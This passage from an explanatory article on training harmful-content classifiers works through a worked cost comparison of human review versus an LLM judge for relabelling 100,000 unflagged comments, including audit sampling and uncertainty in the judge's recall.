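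The unlabelled and labelled prompts came from the same collection, which was designed to cover many kinds of harmful request. An ordinary pool with 4% hidden positives could give worse results, because a model that confidently predicts "safe" for nearly everything would usually be right.

### A choice for 100,000 comments

Suppose a builder has 5,000 correctly flagged comments and 100,000 unflagged ones. It costs $0.50 to have a person read a comment and $0.025 to have a language model read it, in line with Pinterest's 95% saving. The builder estimates that each hidden positive left in the training data will cost $5 in missed harm, and each harmless comment labelled harmful will cost $2 in false alarms. These error costs are invented, and a real builder would have to try several values.

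People first read 500 random unflagged comments for $250 and find 30 harmful ones. That implies about 6,000 hidden positives, so fewer than half of all harmful comments are flagged. The builder then runs the judge on the same 500 comments, and it marks 27 of the 30 harmful comments and 14 of the 470 harmless ones, which gives an r of 90% and an f of 3%. If people make no mistakes, the options compare as follows.

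| Option | Cost of reading | Hidden positives left | Harmless comments mislabelled | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every "safe" label | $250 | 6,000 | 0 | $30,250 |
| Have people read everything | $50,000 | 0 | 0 | $50,000 |
| Let the judge relabel everything | $2,750 | 600 | 2,820 | $11,390 |
| Have people read what the judge marks | $6,860 | 600 | 0 | $9,860 |

The last option is the cheapest. It also adds 5,400 confirmed harmful comments to the 5,000 flagged ones and keeps 2,820 harmless but harmful-looking comments as negatives.

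The judge's 90% comes from only 30 harmful comments, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. At 73%, the last option would cost about $14,450 and still be the best. If the judge had the blind spot from the forum example and found only 28% of the hidden positives, the cost would be about $26,600, little better than doing nothing. The audit would probably reveal this, since the judge would mark only about eight of the 30 comments.

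The builder also needs a test set whose labels don't depend on flags or on the judge. Having people label 2,000 comments drawn at random from all 105,000 would cost $1,000 and provide about 210 harmful examples.

With these costs, keeping the unflagged comments as negatives is the cheapest option when h is below about 1%. An audit of 300 comments that found no hidden positives would therefore justify this, if the flags cover each important kind of harm. At an h of 1%, the pool would have 1,000 hidden positives, or one for every five flagged comments. But if all 1,000 were of one severe kind with only 50 flags, there would be 20 hidden examples for each flagged one. The builder could still use the unread comments as negatives for the common kinds of harm, but would need human-read negatives to train a classifier for the severe kind.
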